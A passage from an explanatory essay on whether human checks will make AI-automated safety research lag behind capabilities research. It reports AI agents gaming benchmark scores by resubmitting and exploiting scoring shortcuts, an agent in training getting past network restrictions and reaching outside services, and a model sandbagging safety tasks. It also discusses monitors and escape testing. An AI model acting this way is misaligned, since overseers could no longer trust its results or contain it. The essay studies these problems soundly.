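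Africa also names developments that could prove the forecast wrong. Better ways to check claims about alignment would turn some formalization into ordinary technical work. Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, might also consist mostly of searching through possibilities, which AI could do well.

### Does capabilities research need just as much judgment?

Capabilities researchers also have to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic lists these as areas where people still have an advantage over AI in developing new models. Benchmarks can mislead capabilities researchers too. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the benchmark scores, so someone had to judge which assumptions were reasonable.

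However, capabilities researchers can often make up for weaker judgment by running more experiments. They can test ten ideas on small models and continue with the ones that score best. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental in this way. Breakthroughs like the transformer are years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

Anthropic suggests that choosing directions makes up less than 10% of the work. If AI greatly sped up everything else, research could go more than ten times faster, though Anthropic doesn't say how it arrived at that figure. Safety researchers can also try many ideas when they have a good benchmark. But if they aren't sure that the benchmark measures the right thing, running more experiments on it won't settle whether it does.

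#### Will commercial pressure improve checking?

Companies lose money when AI produces sloppy work that looks good, so they have a strong reason to make such work easier to catch. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring. People also need fuzzy judgment to design products, plan a business or look for cancer treatments, and methods that make AI reliable at these tasks might help with alignment too.

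One objection is that businesses can often wait for results to show whether work was good. A company that hires a bad head of marketing will eventually notice that it isn't getting new customers, even if nobody there could have judged the marketing plan. It can therefore make good use of AI without solving the problem safety researchers face of judging work before seeing its results. Carlsmith also warns that better checking could come too late, after automated capabilities research has used up much of the time available for alignment.

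In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimated that AI's tendency to make poor work look good was probably hurting safety research only modestly more than capabilities research. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would become much smaller within a year on tasks like his own, and a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is almost as hard as doing it, so he expected the gap between the two fields to grow.

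How much safety research benefits depends on how companies fix the problem. If they collect better training data for capabilities tasks, or make AI extremely good at improving easily measured scores, AI may get no better at safety work that is hard to measure. Better supervision of tasks on which people mostly agree would help with parts of safety research. The problem would mostly go away if good behavior on easily checked tasks reliably carried over to tasks that are harder to check, although Greenblatt doubts this would do much to stop a scheming AI.

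#### Can AI choose a better next step?

There is some evidence that AI is getting better at this part of the work. In Anthropic's test of next-step suggestions, the share of AI suggestions that a Claude judge preferred to the researcher's own choice rose from 51% to 64% in five months. The test covered only 129 moments, so each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

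The sample also favors the AI, since the researcher had made a mistake in every case. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore didn't simply prefer whatever an AI suggested, though it could still have had a smaller bias.

The two results can be combined to estimate whether researchers should let Claude make all of these decisions. If a fraction x of decisions resemble the 129 weak ones and the rest resemble the 127 strong ones, Claude's suggestion wins with this probability:

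0.64x + 0.20(1 − x)

Claude's suggestions would win more than half the time only if researchers were making weak choices more than about 68% of the time. The 20% figure covers several models, so the best one might do better. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion if weak choices were much less common, especially when a researcher can tell that a session is going badly.

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI failed at for a time and then learned. That is plausible, but the test provides much less evidence about safety judgments. If a training run keeps crashing, the cause is often clear by the end of the session, so the judge can see who was on the right track. But a session about whether an honesty test is a good stand-in for scheming may end without an answer, and the judge would then have to make the same fuzzy judgment as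 the researcher.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the records of completed research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, and comparing how well the agents and people continue the work. This would provide known answers to check against, but only for questions that researchers have settled, which are probably the easier ones.

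## What have automated safety researchers achieved?

In two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents outperformed human researchers at safety research. In both, people first chose the problem and how to score the answers, and the agents then did nearly all the work of finding a solution. People still had to work out whether a better score meant a safer model.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

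People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers can study a version of this problem today by using a small model in place of the people. The small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to perform much better than the small one.

Wen and colleagues gave this problem to their nine Claude agents in April. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

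PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. If a student trained on the teacher's labels is right 70% of the time, its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example, these scores correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

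The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, including computing. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112 hours and cost about $17,000, excluding computing, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic's researchers paid experts in the later experiment. The agents worked about seven times as many hours for roughly the same money. They also had more freedom, since the people only tuned existing methods. The agents found a much better solution, but this result can't be converted into a speedup for the same piece of work.

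Some of the agents' methods were simple. One checked whether the teacher had given similar labels to examples that the student represented in similar ways. It kept the half of the examples whose labels fitted this pattern best, trained on those, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues could understand and check the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them.

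#### Cheating and failed transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of having the student predict it. They also found correct answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose.

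Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries that cheated and used only the chat task for the main search because it was harder to game.

They then tested two of the best methods on the math and coding tasks. Anthropic reports that the better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse.

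In the hardest test, one of the agents' best methods raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's own models, by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues tried only one method, and they suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences limited the gain. But they also found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. Somebody still has to test whether a method that does well in a small experiment is useful in a real product.

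### Fixing ten alignment failures

The second experiment, from August, covered much more ground. Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when the user disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
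| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
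| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents worked on one failure at a time:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far, and each chose a method to try.
3. Each agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterward.
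4. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.
5. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used for AI.
6. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result and started again.

A run lasted up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero.

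According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues then checked whether the models had really changed. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents a situation, talks to the model and tries to provoke the bad behavior. The trained models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

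Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to real AI development, using Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is a much better result on a large model than April's. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of Petri audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The early version had already received some alignment training.

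#### Experienced researchers against agents

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours per proposal. Chen and colleagues implemented the proposals and scored them the same way. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

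The people had a serious handicap, because they never saw a result and couldn't adjust their methods. On three of the seven failures, every proposal they made either failed to score above zero or damaged the model's other abilities. The agents also had about 150 attempts, and the best score from many attempts tends to be partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average.

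The size of the agents' advantage also depends on whether average or best results are compared. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues think the experiment supports a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They don't treat the experiment as a direct contest.

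#### Did the agents need human ideas?

Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human proposals and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose where to start. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because the agents drifted toward the same kind of method within about 20 attempts.

This suggests that agents working on a well-studied failure don't need an experienced researcher to choose their first idea. It doesn't show that they could do without human ideas altogether, because every run began with a survey of published work. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. Agents working on a new kind of failure would have no such literature to draw on. When the researchers removed both the survey and internet access, the agents closed 21% of the gap, compared with 29% when they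 had the survey but no internet access. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the GPUs. A single eight-hour proposal from a human cost $1,200.

### What a higher score left out

More searching didn't always make the models safer. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the ranking. The audits rate behavior from 1 to 10, and lower is better.

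| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method from the middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Small models may not be able to get much safer than this, or the benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything that the audit can detect. The researchers audited too few methods to tell which explanation is right. If the benchmarks are the problem, making the agents search ten times faster would help very little until somebody provides a better measure.

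The number of benchmarks mattered as well. A team that optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it, but the same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, also found methods that didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues expected this when they had twelve agents work for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), so they rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original did. Without this check, the agents would have delivered the highest-scoring version, which got 48 points. The best version that passed got 22.

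Their check for lost abilities was weaker in the main experiment. The chosen methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test for all ten failures, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points, but the check would reliably reject a method only if it lowered the score by more than about 11 to 13 points.

The monitor found less cheating than in April, flagging 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. The researchers didn't report any of the flagged methods as results, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

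Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only when an agent works for days. If one trial took three days instead of an hour and a half, 30 trials in a row would take three months instead of two days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

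### Which steps did people keep?

| Step | Weak-to-strong study (April) | Ten failures (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Building the measure | People built three datasets and removed patterns that gave away answers | People chose the benchmarks and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each |
| Choosing where to start | People suggested vague directions | Agents, using published research |
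| Proposing, coding, training and analyzing | Agents | Agents |
| Preventing cheating | People repaired the scoring and disqualified entries | People wrote the rules and an AI monitor enforced them |
| Testing the result elsewhere | People chose the tests | People chose the tests |

The agents' results in the April study would have been worthless if people hadn't kept repairing the scoring. Anthropic's description in *When AI builds itself* of setting the direction as the only meaningful human role is therefore too narrow.

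Human judgment also mattered in August, even though a program did the scoring, because people had used their own fallible judgment to choose the benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in the first version of their report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that they used an objective benchmark instead of a fallible human to decide whether a fix worked. They later dropped the word "objective" and narrowed the title to "well-characterized" failures.

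### What happens to the gated share?

No step inside the August loop waited for a person, so human work made up almost none of the gated share, but experiment latency remained. If five agents try 150 methods in 48 hours, each agent finishes one every 1.6 hours, including half an hour of training. Even if the agents did everything else instantly, they would be at most 3.2 times as fast.

A whole safety project also includes choosing the measure and deciding whether the fix matters. The table gives invented figures for three projects in which finding a fix takes 80 days without AI. In the first, people pick from existing benchmarks. In the second, they have to build a new one. In the third, they use the same benchmarks for five projects, so each project counts only a fifth of the time spent on them.

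| | Existing benchmarks | New benchmark | Shared benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to choose or build the measure | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Days to find a fix | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Days to judge whether the fix matters | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gated share | 20% | 38% | 13% |
| Ceiling | 5 | 2.6 | 7.7 |

The ceilings are based on people doing the other two steps at their old speed, so a project that needs a new measure can go at most 2.6 times faster. A good benchmark that many projects can use raises the ceiling, but somebody still has to judge each fix. In April, judging a method with a high score showed that it did almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.

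### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse without a metric to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave it the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 for model usage and access to GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

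The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small, handmade or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems during the project, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

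Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but newer models might do better. Still, when Opus 4.8 had no score to guide it, it had to decide for itself what would count as good evidence, and did so badly. In the August study, it had a score and could discard a bad idea within two hours.

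### The case for a safety research benchmark

Capabilities researchers already have several benchmarks for how well AI can do their work. In November, frmsaul argued in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026) that safety researchers need a large one of their own. The benchmark, which nobody has built yet, would collect many "number-go-up" tasks, the kind of metric-driven work that Carlsmith described. Examples include making a model resist jailbreaks and finding a flaw that somebody has hidden in a model.

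Researchers would learn from the benchmark which tasks they can hand over and to which model. It could also help expose sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms. The post cites OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra had done this on safety research tasks. A public ranking might push AI companies to compete over whose model is the best safety researcher. Some of the skills would help capabilities research too, but frmsaul thinks this help would be small because so much money and talent already go into capabilities.

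Benchmarks exist for a few parts of safety research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can search about 131,000 of a model's internal features and find the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for features selected by experts. Agents were almost as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right text, but much worse at finding features that change what the model writes. They also often misread their own measurements.

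Unlike the agents in Anthropic's experiments, these agents submitted only one answer and never saw a score while they worked. A benchmark can be used to measure how good an AI already is at safety research, and also to give the AI feedback after each attempt. That feedback let Anthropic's agents overtake people.

A large benchmark would mostly speed up the search for fixes, the step agents already do best. The post accepts that people would still have to decide which metrics are worth improving, but argues that automation would give them more time to do so. The benchmark would raise the limit on overall speedup only if AI also learned from it how to build good measures.

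*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) is one early attempt to automate that step. A person describes in one sentence what a benchmark should test, and an agent builds the whole benchmark, including the tasks, reference solutions and grading. An agent trying to make its tasks difficult can cheat by making them impossible, so a language model checks whether the tasks are feasible and whether they measure what the person asked for. People could check the model's judgment of a math benchmark by solving a few of the problems, but for a scheming benchmark they would first have to decide what scheming looks like.

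## Which human checks are unavoidable, and which are chosen?

In Anthropic's experiments with automated safety researchers, people chose the benchmarks and kept the agents from cheating. A company could drop checks like these at any time and its research would go faster, but sometimes it would no longer know whether its results were right.

An inherent gate is a human check that a company can't remove without losing what the check provides. A chosen gate exists because of a policy, habit or law that people could change. We can tell them apart by asking what the company would lose if AI did the step, and whether it could get the same thing another way.

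| Why a person does the step | What the company would lose | Other ways to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trusts the AI's work yet | Protection against the AI's mistakes | A record of good work, automatic checks, outside assessors |
| The step is a decision about values or acceptable risk | Someone who is responsible for the decision | None, but one decision can cover many cases |
| Company policy or the law requires approval | Whatever the approver actually checks | Depends on what that is |
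| Habit, or too few staff | Nothing | More staff or a better schedule |

A single approval can combine all four. Suppose company policy requires approval before a new model is released, and the process takes 20 days. The paperwork waits 12 days for the next committee meeting, staff spend six days checking test results that an AI wrote up, and managers spend two days deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the committee met whenever it had something to decide, and staff trusted the AI enough to check its work in a day, approval would take three days. Only the managers' two days, a tenth of the original delay, are inherent.

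Delays from habit are the easiest to remove. A result that is ready at a random time waits three and a half days on average for a weekly meeting, but half a day for a daily one. In a project with ten such approvals, switching to daily meetings saves 30 days.

### How evidence replaces checking

People check AI work mainly because they don't know how often it is wrong. A good record can make much of this checking unnecessary. Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen pieces of work and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. This chance is below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n, so an error rate above 3/n is unlikely.

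| Pieces checked without a serious error | Error rate probably below | Human time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |

Once the AI's error rate is low enough for the task, reviewers can switch to spot checks. Human review then takes less time, even if the AI produces more work. An error rate of 1% might be acceptable for drawing charts but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

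The record includes only errors that reviewers can recognize, so it provides less reassurance on fuzzy tasks. It also applies to only one model. Ten reviewers who each spend 20 hours a week on checking need five weeks to complete the 3,000 checks in the last row. If the company adopts a new model every ten weeks and restarts the checks each time, it spends half its time without that level of assurance. Trust in an older model may partly carry over, but a more capable model could also make new kinds of mistakes.

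OpenAI already varies its checks according to how much it trusts a model. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the company's current rules. During training, when OpenAI can't yet rely on a model's alignment, it keeps the model in a sealed environment and monitors it. Before staff can use the model outside that environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security limits and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Staff who use the company's coding agent then generally have to turn on an automatic reviewer, which sends potentially dangerous actions back to the user, so people no longer need to approve every action.

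### Why an AI can't vouch for itself

Asking an AI whether it is trustworthy is easy but provides little evidence, because a model with a hidden goal has as much reason to call itself safe as an honest one does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous goal. If honest and deceptive models would both call themselves safe 99% of the time, that answer leaves the chance at 10%. Passing a test that every honest model passes and half of deceptive models fail would lower it to about 5%.

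Using a second AI as a reviewer helps only if people have reason to trust it, and copies of one model may share the same blind spots. People can test a reviewer by planting flaws in some of the work and counting how many it finds. The count is good evidence of how well the reviewer finds the kinds of flaws people know how to plant.

Sometimes people can trust a result without trusting the AI that produced it. A program can check every step of a formal proof, and a company can time its training code to see whether a change made it faster. Capabilities research has many results like this. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that in safety research, the most direct test may be too dangerous to run. Human judgment is then unavoidable until somebody finds a safe test that is just as informative.

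A company can automate capabilities research before alignment research, whose main purpose is to make AI trustworthy, has succeeded. It would need much less trust in the AI if it split the work into narrow tasks with measurable results, or had different models check each other. It could also go ahead without good evidence that the AI is trustworthy, or trust a model that has deceived it.

Trust can also come from another institution. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot program in which outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises. They make the evidence more credible because they have less reason than the company to want a reassuring answer, but they are still people with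 limited time, so the check isn't much faster.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose a perfectly reliable AI calculates that a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident but would speed up the search for a cancer treatment. The company still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. The AI might choose better, but if the company let it decide, nobody would have taken responsibility for exposing other people to the danger, so making AI more accurate doesn't remove the need for this human check.

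Chan and colleagues warn that if automation greatly reduces the number of human researchers, a handful of people could end up deciding whether to develop dangerous abilities, with few checks on them. Humans would still decide, but with less accountability.

These decisions don't have to take long, because people can make many of them in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. Staff only had to decide whether Astra had reached the level, because the framework already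 required stricter safeguards for models that had.

### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions that should have limited it to searching a stored copy of the web, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), was that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet.

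OpenAI resumed work on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause was probably shorter, because an Associated Press story on KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, places the decision within hours of a disclosure on September 25. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

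This gate delayed research, including safety research, because nobody could run evaluations of the most capable models. Products already on the market were unaffected. In August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". When it moved the paused work to more secure systems, it started with safety and alignment. A company can therefore shorten the delay to safety research by choosing what to restart first.

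AI did part of the work that ended the September pause. OpenAI had its own agents try to escape from their environments, reach forbidden services and contact agents that should have been isolated from them. The agents found several flaws that the company hadn't known about. This search was easy to automate because people can check a reported escape route by trying it themselves. The decision to resume was harder to automate, since people have to trust an agent at least partly when it reports that there is no escape route.

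The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If this applied to all experiments, the same computers could do only 83% as much research computing. Research would then slow by about 8% under Greenblatt's formula, which gives experiment compute an exponent of 0.45. That is a substantial slowdown, but the monitoring doesn't make every experiment wait for a person.

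OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. An internal safety advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The review before public release delays customers' access. The review before staff use can slow research, because researchers must keep using an older model. If their gated share is 0.2, and the new model would do the automated steps 20 times faster than a person, compared with ten times for the old one, they lose about four days of research in a month's delay.

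OpenAI may also add a check to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, it argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It hopes to make this documentation as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, but calls that goal aspirational.

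### Thresholds, reports and audits

Research continues while Anthropic works out whether it has reached its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", so any delay depends on the safeguards that follow. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The measurement takes a long time. METR published its review of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in 32. Unless research pauses for a check, faster research makes the result more out of date when it arrives.

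State laws so far focus on reporting. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require frameworks starting in January 2027, along with incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers can do research while they prepare a report, so these duties take up staff time but don't delay experiments. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California's law, apply to released models and in some cases to internal ones that might evade human oversight.

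Illinois will go further with the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A yearly audit can uncover checks that a company has skipped, but individual experiments and releases don't have to wait for it.

| Gate | What it slows | Does it delay research or release? |
|---|---|---|
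| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of its best models | Research, including safety research |
| OpenAI's review before staff use | Access to the new model for employees | Research, indirectly |
| OpenAI's review before public release | Access for customers | Release |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Nothing until the company reaches it | Depends on the safeguards that follow |
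| Incident reports in California and New York | Staff who investigate and report | Neither directly |
| Annual audits in Illinois | Staff who work with the auditors | Neither directly |

All of these gates are chosen, since a company or legislature could abolish them, but what they provide may be hard to replace. For example, if OpenAI stopped reviewing models before its staff used them, it would still need to know whether a model was safe around its source code and internal messages.

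### Will competition remove the chosen gates?

A company that drops a slow check can get ahead of one that keeps it. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects developers to remove people from the process as soon as they stop contributing to the work, and expects competition to weaken products designed to keep people involved. Chan and colleagues also point out that a company able to oversee its AI may decide not to, because oversight takes time and money.

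Removing chosen gates could speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose gates take up 40% of the time in both fields, so that each has a speedup ceiling of 2.5. Suppose also that chosen gates take up three quarters of that time in capabilities research, where benchmarks can replace most human checks, but only one quarter in safety research. If companies remove all the chosen gates, the ceiling rises to 10 for capabilities research and 3.3 for safety research. These shares are invented, but the argument holds whenever capabilities research has more checks that a company can drop without making its results less useful.

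Some company rules already allow for this pressure. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI's behavior in 2026 is evidence against the simplest version of the argument. Despite intense competition, it added gates that slowed its own capabilities research. It did this after its agents had broken into another company's systems, while lawmakers and outside experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. Accidents and public pressure can therefore lead companies to add gates, even though competition can lead them to remove some. It is much less certain that these gates will last through a long period without accidents.

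A rule that requires safety evidence before release gives a company a commercial reason to hire safety researchers and speed up their work, because capabilities research then has to wait for safety research. Suppose a company can develop a new model every three months but needs five months to collect the safety evidence for each one. In 15 months, it can develop five models but release at most three. Developing models twice as fast wouldn't help it release any more of them, but collecting the evidence twice as fast would let it release all five.

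But a rule that covers only release lets the company keep developing models. After 15 months, it has two models that the public hasn't seen, and its staff may be using them to build the next one. A rule that also covered training, like the one OpenAI has proposed for reinforcement learning runs, would slow development to the pace at which the company can gather safety evidence.

Either rule also gives the company a reason to accept weaker evidence. If AI can write ten reassuring papers in a day, the rule will slow capabilities research only if someone, preferably from outside the company, can reject papers whose evidence doesn't support their conclusions.

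Rivals without such a rule would gain an advantage, so a rule that applies to everyone is likely to last longer. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI called for one such approach, which combines collective action among AI companies to control the pace of development with government measures that change the companies' incentives and make their activities easier to monitor. It said it would propose specific policies later.

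### Is institutional capacity the real limit?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers matter more than a lack of intelligence. Many plans for automating this research assume instead that better AI will remove the main obstacle. The paper criticizes the idea that AI will become better at alignment research at about the same rate as it becomes more dangerous, which leads some forecasters to conclude that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

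If that is right, the timing in those forecasts is a serious problem. Suppose a company needs 18 months to hire and train people who can judge safety evidence, to agree on standards with outside assessors, and to give somebody the authority to stop a training run. If it waits until a 12-month critical period begins, it will finish six months after the period ends, however capable its AI is by then.

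In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes of an alert. A smarter monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes, because most of the delay came after the company had the information it needed.

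The same incident also supports a reply to the paper, which is that technology can take over part of what an institution does. OpenAI now automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output from a central system within 35 seconds. Stopping is easier to automate than starting, because an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time while a mistaken start could let a dangerous model escape.

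More capable AI could relieve the shortage in other ways. Chan and colleagues note that a company can monitor AI agents continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with employees. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

How much AI can help with human checks depends on what is in short supply. AI can provide more hours of monitoring and testing, but its approval can't be as independent as an outside assessor's, and researchers may spend the time it saves them on capabilities research instead of oversight. The case for using AI is strongest for checks with clear results, such as whether an agent has escaped, and weakest for the judgments that safety cases depend on.

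Companies could provide evidence on this question by recording how their human checks change. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track researchers' time, how much the company uses AI in high-stakes decisions, and what it permits AI systems to do. If AI relieves the shortage, researchers should spend less time on routine checks without missing more errors. If they spend less time but miss more errors, the company has removed checks that it still needed.

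## How far could safety research fall behind?

If companies can drop fewer human checks in safety research than in capabilities research, AI will speed up safety research less. Nobody has measured how much less. The following calculation is illustrative, with inputs chosen to show which assumptions matter most.

Suppose AI makes the automated steps 20 times faster in both fields, and the gated steps originally took 10% of the time in capabilities research and 30% in safety research. By Amdahl's formula, capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 6.9 and safety research by a factor of 3.0, so the speedup in safety research is 43% as large.

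After a year, capabilities researchers have done work that used to take 6.9 years, and safety researchers have done work that used to take 3.0 years. If capabilities research stopped at that point, safety researchers would need another 16 months to catch up.

The other rows of the table use the CES formula, in which extra automated work can make up for some of the slow work.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capabilities speedup | Safety speedup | Safety's relative pace | Relative pace as k grows without limit |
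|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 6.9 | 3.0 | 43% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 44% | 11% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 14.8 | 8.1 | 55% | Falls toward zero |

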